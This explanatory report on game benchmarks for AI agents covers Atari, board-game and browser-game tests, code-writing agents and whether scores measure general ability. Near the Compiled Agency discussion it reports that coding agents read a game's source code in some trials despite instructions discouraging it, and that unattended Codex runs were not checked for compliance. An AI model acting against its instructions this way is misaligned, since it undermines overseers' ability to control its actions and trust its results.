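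An agent that fails at first may recover quickly, as Javed and colleagues' agents did after moving to a second robot. A test that freezes the network measures only what the agent can do immediately. Researchers who make claims about adaptation should also report how many hours the agent needs to get back to its old score.

People can also adapt to new goals, which varied levels do not test. Lake and colleagues list several goals one could give someone who knows Frostbite: get the lowest possible score, stay alive as long as possible, touch every ice floe exactly once, or beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. A person can start on any of these immediately. DQN has learned only which actions lead to points, so it would need new rewards and new training for each goal.

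### Practising a board game

Unlike DQN, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have already learned a great deal from text before they start playing, and they can take on a new goal when someone describes it. It has been unclear whether they get better with practice.

The research group Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch chose it because few people have written about it, so models are unlikely to know good strategies already, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so difficulty interpreting images is not much of a handicap. Models are even less likely to know strategies for newly invented games. The opening section has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours to play through. A model gets the rulebook and usually plays the section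 ten times, and only the last two playthroughs count. Its network doesn't change as it plays, so it can remember earlier attempts only through notes it writes for itself and summaries of what came before.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported no sign that AI models improved, even over 30 playthroughs. An expert human had completed 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models remained far below that. Their main weakness was taking too much fatigue, a form of damage that uses up the player's cards and shortens the day. Random play took 3.5 fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1, and the expert took about 0.6. The models also kept choosing similar decks instead of using their practice games to try others. A written strategy guide helped them complete only two to three and a half more objectives.

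Epoch then paid 15 people to play under nearly the same conditions, and 13 of them finished. To measure how much people learned, it compared the best of their last two scores with the best of their first two. For models, it used a separate set of runs with no practice games, which isolates the effect of practice more cleanly. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

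Here too, a model could score high without much learning. Epoch AI reported in an October 2026 update that GPT-6 Astra had achieved perfect scores in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card, which let it avoid most of the difficulties of fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch considered this legitimate play but banned the card, because the test was supposed to measure learning and not whether a model could find one trick. Several other leading models scored about the same after the ban, since they had never discovered how powerful the card was.

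By late 2026, the conclusion from July no longer held. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ten playthroughs would take a person roughly 20 to 40 hours, far more than the tester's two hours on an Atari game but only a few per cent of DQN's 926 hours. Epoch warns that its measure may exaggerate how much people learn, because the players knew their first games wouldn't count and may not have been trying for points. If so, the gap between human and model learning on this game is smaller than measured.

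## Language models as players and as programmers of players

A language model can play an arcade game by choosing every move itself, or it can write a program that plays. The same model can do poorly in one role and well in the other. In 2026, separate projects tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in each role on Atari games. When it chose the moves, it nearly always scored below agents trained on a single game, and it reported no shark in a frame where a white one was plainly visible. It also wrote a program that reached Breakout's maximum score of 864.

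### Choosing every move

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as players on 20 Atari games. The models play through a harness, the software that supplies a model's observations and memory and carries out its moves. It sends the model the rules, the current frame and some earlier frames and moves. The model replies with a short explanation and one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game pauses until the reply arrives. Each model played every game ten times, for 30 seconds of game time per run, with sticky actions off.

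Each run lasts 30 seconds, and if a model runs out of lives, the game restarts immediately. Fu and colleagues chose to restart the game because scores in whole games depended too much on how cautiously a model played. In Phoenix, a shooting game, adding one sentence that told Gemini 2.5 Flash to prioritize avoiding bombs raised its average score from 178 to 195. The fixed length makes runs easier to compare, but it also removes most of the reward for staying alive, and survival accounts for much of the difference between good and bad players in a full game.

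Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest among the language models, and random play came near the bottom. Existing reinforcement learning agents, with a separate network trained for each game, were available to download for 16 of the games. Tested under the same conditions, these agents ranked first in 14 of them.

AtariBench measures the gap between language models and trained agents, but it has no human scores, so the gap to people is unknown. The researchers played every game to check that a person could work out the controls and scoring from a 30-second clip, but they published no results. The human tester's scores are not a substitute, because they come from much longer games, which could last up to five minutes in the 2015 table and possibly 30 minutes in the later one. Fu and colleagues also count 30 frames to a second, while the console produced 60, so their 30 seconds may be only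 15 seconds of normal play.

An earlier test, *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), did find large gaps between models and human players. It gave the models a written description of the game instead of a picture. But those models were small even for 2025, with seven or eight billion parameters.

### Seeing which way the ball is moving

To find out why the models played badly, Fu and colleagues wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about short sequences of frames from ten of the games. Perception questions were about what is in a frame, such as how many yellow fish there are in Fishing Derby. Motion questions were about how things move, such as whether a fish is swimming left or right. Decision questions were about what to do, such as which way to move the line to catch the fish. They asked each model every question five times.

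| Model | Reasoning effort | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Low | 61% | 65% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (did not play) | High | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Across the models that played and answered the questions, accuracy ranged from 61% to 100% on perception, 47% to 74% on motion and 48% to 94% on decisions. Motion was the weakest area for most of them. A guess between left and right is correct half the time, so the lowest motion scores suggest some models could hardly tell which way things were moving.

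More reasoning did not reliably help on the questions or in the games. At the higher reasoning setting, overall accuracy fell from 86% to 82% for GPT-5.4 and from 84% to 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 64% to 68% for Claude Opus 4.6.

One likely reason is that many mistakes begin before any planning. Fu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, examine 100 turns in which GPT-5.4 had gone wrong. It attributed 66 of them to a mistaken idea of where things were or how they were moving, and only 15 to a bad plan based on a mostly correct idea. In a Breakout game, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then chose five moves to the right. Longer reasoning from the same mistake would still send the paddle the wrong way. (GPT-5.6-Sol can misread frames too, so these counts are approximate.)

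GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were no longer among the strongest models by December 2026. GPT-5.6-Sol, which Fu and colleagues used only as a judge, answered 93% of the motion questions correctly, so newer models may have largely overcome this weakness. But answering such questions is easier than playing. GPT-5.4 chose the right move in 94% of the decision questions and still lost to the trained agents in nearly every game.

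### How much the harness matters

The amount of history in the prompt affected how the models played. By default, the harness shows the model its last three turns and the last three in which its score changed or it lost a life, about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Fu and colleagues also tried keeping the whole run in the prompt, which can take more than 100,000 tokens. This usually didn't improve play, and sometimes the model stopped playing. In the second half of its Breakout runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing in 49% of its turns with the full history, compared with 0.7% with the short history.

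Earlier frames can also mislead a model about where objects are now. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as being to the right of the chicken, as it had been in earlier frames, but the car had already crossed to the left. The researchers retested 28 cases in which models had got positions wrong. The models made a position error in 11 cases when given the same history as before, and in three when given only the current frame.

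Written messages about points and lost lives helped weaker models. With them, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.3 points in Breakout instead of 1.5, mainly because it detected that it had lost the ball and had to serve another. The messages made no measurable difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.6 in Breakout when it had to choose one action at a time, and 3.7 when it could choose up to ten. In the other seven combinations of model and game tested, scores did not differ significantly between the default and shorter sequences of actions.

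These effects are large as percentages but only about a point each, so they don't explain why the models played so much worse than trained agents. A more elaborate harness can help far more. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) required models to complete popular 1990s games using only the screen and a description of the aims and controls. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach the first checkpoint of Pokémon Crystal. Yet it had completed the very similar Pokémon Blue in a separate project, with a harness that marked which squares it could walk on and kept a map taken from the game's memory. The project's developer also changed the harness during the run and sometimes gave the model direct instructions.

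A score from such a project measures the model and harness together. This is a reasonable way to learn what the technology can do with help, but it can't show how well the model would play with the screen alone.

### When the game doesn't wait

Pausing is the biggest favour a harness can do a language model. *AutoPILOT* (2026), a paper on a harness for live play, reports that most game-playing agents of this kind rely on it. AtariBench shows why. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 27,938 replies for its 200 runs, or about 140 for every 30 seconds of play. To keep up with a game that didn't pause, it would have had to reply roughly every fifth of a second. (The replies cost about $522 for 100 minutes of game time.)

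The first well-known attempt to measure how much live play lowers models' scores is hard to interpret. In VideoGameBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed an average of 0.48% of the ten test games when they ran live, and 1.6% in a version that paused while the model chose its next action. The averages differ only because the paused version has three test games instead of ten. In both versions, the model reached one checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8% of that game, and made no measurable progress in any other. Pausing did help GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which reached the Kirby checkpoint only in the paused version.

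*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving models the same tasks in paused and live games. It used six types of game, including Snake, Tetris and a Mario-style platform game, and described each situation in text so that models didn't have to read the screen. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to reply, while Jev, a model designed to pick quickly from a list of options, took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types when the games paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 and Jev averaged 13.5, on a scale where 100 is a target set by the researchers.

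A short delay can ruin a good move. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model read the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to reply and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake had moved one square further by the time it turned, and it hit an obstacle.

The best of the fast models averaged only 16.6, so speed alone was not enough. Pan and colleagues then combined the two kinds of model. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused games and wrote short instructions. Jev played the next live games alone, following those instructions. After two rounds, Jev's average rose to 24.2.

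Scores on live tests also depend on the speed of the computers that run the model. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a different test from Pan and colleagues' RealtimeBench, avoids this by moving the game forward a fixed amount for each token a model writes. A model that reasons at length still loses time, but faster computers no longer improve its score.

Pausing doesn't solve every problem either. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Luna solved only 29.8% of the real-time tasks even when they paused for it.

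Progress since VideoGameBench has been fast with a stronger model and a game that pauses. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all of Portal, a 3D puzzle game from 2007. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the game stopped while the model worked out its next moves, and the harness supplied the player's position as well as screenshots. The model made 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571 at list prices. The full recording lasts about 24 hours, or about two with the pauses cut out.

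The enthusiast who set up the run, known online as CozyBlaze, said nobody should treat it as a benchmark. It was a single playthrough, and guides to Portal's puzzles have been online for years, so the model may already have known some solutions. Still, in spring 2025 the best models could not get past the first few minutes of most games, even when the games paused, so finishing a long 3D game is an advance. It is weak evidence about whether Astra could play Breakout at normal speed.

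### Racing against human records

*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, October 2026) compares language models with human records in speedrunning, in which players compete to complete a game or level as quickly as possible. It covers nine games, most of them longer or more complex than Atari games.

In Pokémon Blue, agents chose their moves from screenshots during play. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to win the first badge, about four times the human record of roughly 40,435. GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. A test that only recorded whether an agent won the badge would have rated all three equally.

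Fujinuma and colleagues also let agents prepare a complete list of inputs in advance. An agent submitted a list, was told whether it reached the goal and in how many frames, and edited it, usually for 200 rounds. No agent matched a human record this way, and even the best agent took more than twice as long as the record on average.

With many more attempts, agents closed most of the gap on short levels. When agents could try up to 200 lists per round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the record on a level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game. GLM 5.2 came within 3% on the first level of Super Mario Land, after about 220,000 attempts over 114 hours.

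These agents had an advantage over the record holders, who had to press the buttons themselves at normal speed. A finished list works like the Brute's stored moves and would fail if the game changed. The near-records are therefore evidence of patient search rather than fast or adaptable play. A poor starting point also held the agents back. Five models given a slow but working route of 9,498 frames through the SuperTux level shortened it by at most about 11%. When the same models started without a route, they found routes of 1,918 to 2,432 frames.

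### A program that plays Breakout

A program can do better than a fixed list because it can react to what happens. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), Kuang, Rong and colleagues used a language model to improve short Python programs for three Atari games. These scored 21 in Pong, 353 in Breakout and 1,200 in Space Invaders, and beat the human tester in the first two. The programs received the positions and speeds of the objects instead of a picture, and the researchers wrote an outline of each program and some advice on strategy.

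Jiayi Weng gave the model less help. Weng maintains EnvPool, a software library for running games and other training tasks, and wanted a lightweight way to check that the games worked properly. Weng's idea, described in *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), was to have Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write players that used no neural network. Codex ran on GPT-5.4.

The first request, for a strategy that solves Breakout, produced a mediocre player. Weng then asked Codex to maintain a whole cycle of work:

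1. Try out the controls and find where the game shows or stores the positions of objects.
2. Write a program that plays, and run it for full games.
3. Record the scores and make videos.
4. Look for the cause of each failure and change the program.
5. Simplify the code and check that the score hasn't dropped.

Codex first found the ball and paddle by their colours on the screen. It then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for numbers that changed with their positions. With those numbers, the program can calculate where the ball will come down:

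steps until the ball arrives = height above the paddle / downward speed

landing point = current position + sideways speed × steps

Suppose the ball is 60 dots above the paddle, and each step it falls three dots and moves two dots to the right. With no wall in the way, it will reach the paddle's height in 20 steps, 40 dots further right. If there is a wall 22 dots to the right, the ball will bounce off it and come back 18 dots, so the paddle should move to four dots right of the ball's current position.

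The first version scored 99, and an early change raised that to 387. Codex then found and fixed three problems:

| Score before | What went wrong | What Codex changed | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387 | The ball followed the same path forever and hit no more bricks | After a long time without points, hit the ball slightly off-centre | 507 |
| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead of such balls | 839 |
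| 839 | The off-centre hits made the paddle miss near the end of the game | Return to the normal aim as the ball gets close, and allow for the paddle's slight delay | 864 |

Codex needed more than the score to diagnose the first problem. The video and the record of the last moves showed that the ball was going round in a loop. The program was already returning every ball, but a person who saw only the score of 387 points might have kept improving the paddle's accuracy.

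The final program scored the maximum of 864 in each of three games. Codex then replaced the memory readings with code that found the ball, paddle and bricks in the picture. This version also reached 864, after seven games and 14,504 steps. Weng warns against treating 14,504 steps as the number needed to learn Breakout from the screen, because Codex had already worked out the strategy using the console's memory.

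The program succeeds at what the language models had difficulty with in AtariBench. A model looking at a series of frames may misjudge which way the ball is moving, but a program that has found the ball always gets the direction right by subtracting the ball's last position from its current one. GPT-5.4 had to work this out only once, while writing the code, instead of judging the ball's direction several times a second.

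### The same method on 57 games

Breakout suits this approach unusually well because its rules are simple and the ball's path is easy to calculate. Weng therefore ran Codex on all 57 standard Atari games, three times each with the console's memory and three times each with the screen, for a total of 342 runs. All runs used the same instructions, which forbade training a neural network or reading the game's source code, and nobody gave Codex hints along the way. Each run could use up to 20 million frames, or about 93 hours of play.

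Codex's programs had a median result of 83% on the tester's scale, compared with 80% and 98% for two standard versions of PPO. The programs were therefore about as good as these trained agents in a typical game, though both were well below the strongest agents, such as MuZero.

The 83% slightly overstates Codex's performance, because it uses whichever of the two inputs, memory or screen, worked better in each game. At about 10 million steps, Codex's median was 81% with the screen and 59% with memory, compared with 88% and 92% for the two versions of PPO. Counting only the best of Codex's six runs in each game raises its median to 118%, but the best of six will usually score higher than a typical run.

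After a million steps of play, Codex's median was 32% with the screen and 26% with memory, well above PPO's at the same point. Codex was much more sample-efficient early on, but the step count leaves out the computing it used to read records, watch videos and write code. The count also leaves out whatever GPT-5.4 had learned about these games, or about bouncing balls, from its training text, while PPO started from nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that Codex needed fewer resources overall.

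The programs did comparatively well in Asterix, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner.

Montezuma's Revenge was one of the hardest cases. The best run scored 400 points, while the tester scored 4,753. The program in that run followed a fixed route of 86 stored actions and hardly used the screen. Weng presents the game as an example of what ordinary rules can't express, because a player has to time a long series of moves and recover when one goes wrong.

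Weng ran all the games with sticky actions off. The Montezuma route would almost certainly fail with them on, for the same reason the Brute did. The Breakout program tracks the ball, so it should do much better, although its small correction for the paddle's delay assumes that the delay is constant. These results don't show how much of the 83% would remain with sticky actions on.

Scores also differ in whose ability they measure. In the early Ms. Pac-Man contests, they measured the ability of the people who wrote the programs. In Weng's experiment, Codex wrote the code, so the scores are evidence of how well GPT-5.4 can investigate a game and write code for it, but not evidence that it can play the game itself.

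### One model in both roles

GPT-5.4's results as a player and as a programmer come from very different tests. In AtariBench, it had 30 seconds per run and no practice, while in Weng's experiment it had up to 93 hours of play to try things out. Some of the difference between the results must come from that practice rather than from writing code.

In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B as both player and programmer under more similar conditions. They used GameWorld, a collection of 34 browser games with five tasks each. The games kept running, and the agents saw only the screen. When the model played directly, it could queue several seconds of moves so that its character didn't stand still while it prepared the next ones. As a programmer, it had up to eight one-minute attempts and could revise its program after each one.

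On 31 of the hardest tasks, Qwen3.8-27B got 26.5% of the way to the goal on average when it played directly and 32.3% when it wrote programs to play. The programs did better on 20 of the tasks. But Qiu and colleagues counted the best of each program's eight attempts, while they averaged the runs of direct play. Taking the best of four runs for each task raises direct play to 36.9%, above the programs' 32.3%. So the comparison is only weak evidence that writing code works better.

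The results on all 170 tasks are stronger, though they compare two different models. Programs written by Qwen3.8-27B averaged 47.8%, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for fast play averaged 30.9%. Even the small model's best of four runs, at 44.6%, was below the programs' average. On the arcade games alone, the programs averaged 42.8% and the small model 27.4%.

The programs' clearest advantage is speed. When Qwen3.8-27B played directly, it typically took about four seconds to reply, and even at its best setting it had no move ready 43% of the time. A program it wrote for the number puzzle 2048 read the board and chose a move in about 5 milliseconds.

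Newer models write programs that play much better. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, asked coding agents to write programs for an unpublished dungeon game and tested the results on 80 versions of it that the agents had not seen. Programs by Claude Opus 4.8 won 39% of these games, those by Claude Fable 5 won 85% and those by GPT-6 Astra won 98%. When agents had to write a program in one attempt, without trying the game, even the best averaged no more than 27%. Testing and revising accounted for most of the gain, as they had for Breakout.

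The agents also wrote programs for StarCraft II, a strategy game. Against the strongest built-in opponent, which is allowed to cheat, Astra's programs won 33 of 48 games and Fable 5's won none. The programs that Astra had developed against a weaker opponent won nearly every game against that opponent, but at most one game in six against the strongest.

Huang and Xiao's records also show something that scores alone would not. In 30 of 292 trials with the dungeon game, the agent read the game's source code, although the instructions discouraged it. Those agents did no better in the final test. Weng's instructions banned reading the source code, but the 342 runs were unattended, so someone would have to check the records to know whether Codex always obeyed.

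## Whether arcade scores measure a general ability

A high score at Breakout shows that a program can get a high score at Breakout. A claim about general capability needs several more steps, which people rarely write out:

1. The games in the test require varied abilities.
2. An agent with a high score in a game has the abilities the game requires.
3. Those abilities also work outside the games.
4. So an agent with high scores across the whole set is generally capable.

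One can also argue that an agent with low scores is not generally capable, because a generally capable agent would have the abilities these games require, and this agent lacks them.

Both arguments depend on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Either argument can fail while the other holds. An agent may score high by using a shortcut, as the Brute did by replaying stored moves. It may also score low for a reason unrelated to the ability, such as a harness that discards what the agent has worked out.

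### How varied the 57 games are

Testing a method on all 57 Atari games takes a lot of computation, so Aitchison and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would give nearly the same result. They collected published scores for 62 learning methods and put them on a logarithmic scale so that a few enormous scores would not dominate. For each possible set of five games, they then fitted a formula that predicts a method's median score over all 57 games from its scores in those five.

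| Games used for the prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Name This Game | 27% |
| Best three | 14% |
| Best five ("Atari-5") | 10% |
| Best ten | 7% |
| The seven games in DQN's 2013 paper | 39% |

The best set of five games for predicting the median score was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Using these five, the formula predicted a median of 2,091% for MuZero, compared with an actual median of 2,041%. A single well-chosen game predicted the median better than the seven games on which DQN was originally tested.

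Scores on five of the 57 games can predict the rest this well only because some of the games require related abilities. Some games are close to duplicates. Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, another game about eating dots in a maze, had the most similar scores of any pair, so an average over the full set counts much the same skill twice.

But the correlations don't show that most of the games require the same ability, because differences in practice could also produce them. The 62 methods had very different amounts of practice, and a method with hundreds of times more practice will score higher in nearly every game, whatever each game requires.

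The predictions were also poor for games where rewards are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Scores in Skiing correlated negatively with scores in Ms. Pac-Man (−0.51), so methods that did well in one tended to do badly in the other. These games require something different, but there are too few to affect the median much. Aitchison and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the hard-exploration games separately.

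The 57 Atari games are more varied than their median score suggests, though not as varied as one might expect from so many games. No Atari game tests whether an agent can follow a long argument or negotiate with someone.

### Games that better agents fail

School examiners have a method for checking whether a question separates strong students from weak ones. It is called item response theory, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied it to Atari. They treated each game as an exam question and each learning method as a student, who passes by reaching the human tester's score. The chance of passing is

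P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the method's ability, b is the game's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the game separates strong methods from weak ones. In a game with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a method with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of passing, one with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance, and one with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. A computer estimates all three numbers from the table of passes and failures.

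The data covered about 40 methods and 49 games. The analysis left out eight games because every method got the same result on them. All the methods passed Krull and failed Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge, Asteroids and four others. A game that every method fails can't be used to rank them, although it may become useful later. A year after this analysis, MuZero easily beat the tester's score in Ms. Pac-Man.

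Of the remaining 41 games, 37 had positive discrimination, as a good exam question should. The other four had negative discrimination, meaning that better methods were less likely to pass. Tennis had an estimated discrimination of −0.13 and an estimated difficulty of 8.22. With these values, the formula gives a method of average ability (0) a 74% chance of passing and a much better one (2) only 69%, so passing the tester in Tennis is no evidence of ability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that Tennis has negative discrimination because an agent can avoid losing points by never serving.

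Fu and colleagues ran a similar check on language models, testing whether scores in each of AtariBench's 20 games separated the models from random play and from one another. Scores in 18 of the games clearly did. This makes the scores useful for ranking models, but it doesn't establish which ability the ranking reflects.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also proposed a measure of generality. A pocket calculator that fails only on very large numbers is still a general multiplier, they argue, while one that can multiply only even numbers is not. By the same reasoning, a general agent should succeed at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fail only above it. They group the games by difficulty, measure how much an agent's results vary within each group, and calculate

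generality = 1 / (sum of the variances within the groups)

On Atari, this measure had almost no correlation with ability (−0.16). The researchers found this reassuring because it suggests that methods had not improved by specialising in a few kinds of game. But it also means that methods with higher ability were not more general in this sense. The estimate is rough because there were only a few groups of about ten games each, and many of the methods were variants of DQN.

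### Skill that practice can buy

Even if the games were perfectly varied, a high score might show only that an agent had practised enough. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can raise a program's skill at a fixed task almost without limit by giving it more practice or building in more of their own knowledge, so its skill reflects what they put in. He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, a definition that the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) adopts.

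Agent57's result in Skiing is a good example of what he meant, since it took the equivalent of 41 years of play. Agents also did worse in Freeway when the cars stopped, which supports his view.

The argument applies when people use the score to predict how the program would handle something new, but the program's skill at the game is still real.

Others think breadth can solve the problem. Aitchison and colleagues cite an older definition of machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and therefore see Atari's mix of genres as a strength. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, go much further, proposing to test AI on a representative sample of all the games people could invent and enjoy. They argue that people create games partly to prepare for life, so games exercise abilities such as planning, navigation and dealing with others.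 An agent that could learn any such game as well as a person would need most of those abilities.

This reply works well for a test that keeps adding new games, because developers can't train an agent in advance on a game that nobody has written yet. Ying and colleagues also want agents and people to have the same amount of play, so they accept much of Chollet's point. The reply is a weak defense of a fixed list of 57 games on which each agent trains separately. Games also leave out much of what people don't enjoy, including a good deal of ordinary work, so even a perfect sample of games would miss some useful abilities.

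### Whether skill at games carries over

A network trained only on Pong has no use outside Pong, so for most Atari agents the question is whether the learning method also works on other tasks. A language model uses the same network for the games and for its other tasks, so we can ask whether the network's own skill carries over.

In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on six well-known games and found that results in individual games were related to other core abilities. The paper's earlier version, *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), compares how eight of the models ranked on the games with how they ranked on 20 other tests. Models that were good at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, also tended to be good at mathematics and coding. Results in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game with a lot of dialogue, were closest to those on a language test.

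With only eight models, some of these relationships are probably due to chance. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much. Comparing the other five games with 20 tests gives 100 pairs, and about five would pass the usual test of significance even if nothing were related. The researchers also predicted game rankings from five kinds of ability. The predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual rankings for Sokoban, but only 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048. A formula with five weights and a constant can fit eight models closely even when there is no real relationship.

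A training experiment in the same version is more informative. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simplified Sokoban or Tetris and then tested it on other tasks:

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3% | 24.2% | 13.3% |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0% | 17.6% | 49.5% |
| Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, on a 2D grid | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
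| WebShop, finding products in an online shop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| BIRD, database queries | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

Some skill carried over to the other game, to planning and to online shopping. None carried over to mathematics or coding, and the coding score fell. Yet in the comparison of models, scores in mathematics and coding were the most closely related to Sokoban scores. This is probably because stronger models are better at most things, including Sokoban, not because Sokoban and coding use the same skill.

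A model's score on a game such as Sokoban may be a fair clue to how well it codes if developers have not trained it on that game. After such training, its Sokoban score can double while its coding score falls.

Training on many games carries over better to new games. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 307 hours of play by AI systems and trained a nine-billion-parameter model on recordings from 518 browser games. The model's average progress towards the goals rose from 14.3% to 31.2% on 50 games it had never seen, and from 30.0% to 53.1% on GameWorld's browser games. Part of the gain may come from learning to use a keyboard and mouse, which helps in every browser game. The result is good evidence of a general skill at browser games, which is narrower than general capability.

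### Practising on famous games

Researchers have been adjusting their methods to the same Atari games since 2013, so even an untrained agent benefits from years of other people's experiments. ALE's developers had planned to keep tuning games separate from test games, and Aitchison and colleagues tried to restore that separation. They suggest developing methods on Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge, and using the Atari-5 games only for the final result. This can prevent new overfitting but can't remove what has already occurred. For example, Q\*bert, one of the five test games, was also one of the seven on which DeepMind first presented DQN.

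Developers may not know what practice a language model has had with a game. Strategy guides for famous games are widely available online, and so is the source code for some of them. Forbidding a model to read the source code, as Weng did with Codex, doesn't remove anything it already learned about the game in training.

*LMGAME-BENCH* directly tests for such memories. The researchers measured how closely each model could reproduce fan transcripts of Ace Attorney posted online. Models that reproduced them more closely also scored higher in the game. When the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the dialogue and required the models to reason through their answers, this relationship disappeared, and the ranking instead followed how well the models reasoned. For Super Mario Bros., they asked models to order shuffled pictures from the first level. A few did moderately well, but performance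 on this task had no significant relation to how far the models got in the game.

Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush were not checked for memorisation, because these games have so many possible positions that a model is unlikely to have seen the same one before. But a model could still have memorised general advice. Guides to 2048, for example, recommend keeping the largest tile in a corner, which helps from any position.

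A high score on a famous game is weaker evidence of general ability, because the agent may have had help that a new game would not provide. The same help can make a low score more informative. If a model was trained on several guides to Breakout and still moves the paddle the wrong way, its failure is not due to a lack of information about the game.

### A hundred rebuilt games

Ying and colleagues built AI GameStore, released in February 2026, to reduce the advantage of familiarity. They started with about 7,500 games from the charts of Apple's App Store and Steam, a shop for PC games, and chose popular ones that a person could play within a few minutes. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a simplified version of each. A researcher played it and told the model what to fix, usually four or five times. Each game took about half an hour to make, and the first set has 100. The researchers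 published a tenth of them and kept the rest private.

The 106 people recruited online each played ten of the games, for two minutes per game and with no practice beforehand, so every game had about ten human players. Seven language models each played every game three times. The game paused after each second of play so the model could choose its next actions, and the model could keep notes.

For each game, the researchers set the median human score to 100 and expressed the model's score on that scale. They raised results below 1 to 1 and lowered results above 10,000 to 10,000. Then they took the geometric mean by multiplying the 100 results together and taking the hundredth root. The best model reached 8.5% of the human level. The models tested included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

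The 8.5% doesn't describe a typical game. The models got almost nowhere in 30 to 40% of the games and often reached 10 to 30% of the human level in the others. Suppose a model scores 30 in two thirds of the games and the minimum of 1 in the rest. Its geometric mean is

30^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) = 9.7

An ordinary average of the same results would be about 20. If the researchers had set the minimum at 0.1 instead of 1, the geometric mean would be 4.5. The models scored far below people on all of these measures, but the size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers treated the failures.

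Slow reactions explain little of the gap between model and human scores, because the gap was about as large in games that need hardly any timing, such as puzzles. Models did worst in games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. However, scores also fell as games required more abilities at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from memory or planning alone.

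The games are new programs, but people who compared them with the originals rated their rules as very similar (86 out of 100, against 17 for unrelated games). A model can't have memorised their levels, but both the models and the human players probably knew similar games. Games used to test how well a player learns unfamiliar rules need to be less like existing ones.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to be less familiar to players. Its games are played in turns on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, so speed doesn't matter. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or even the aim. The designers allowed only very basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys, which had helped people so much in Dubey and colleagues' platform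 game.

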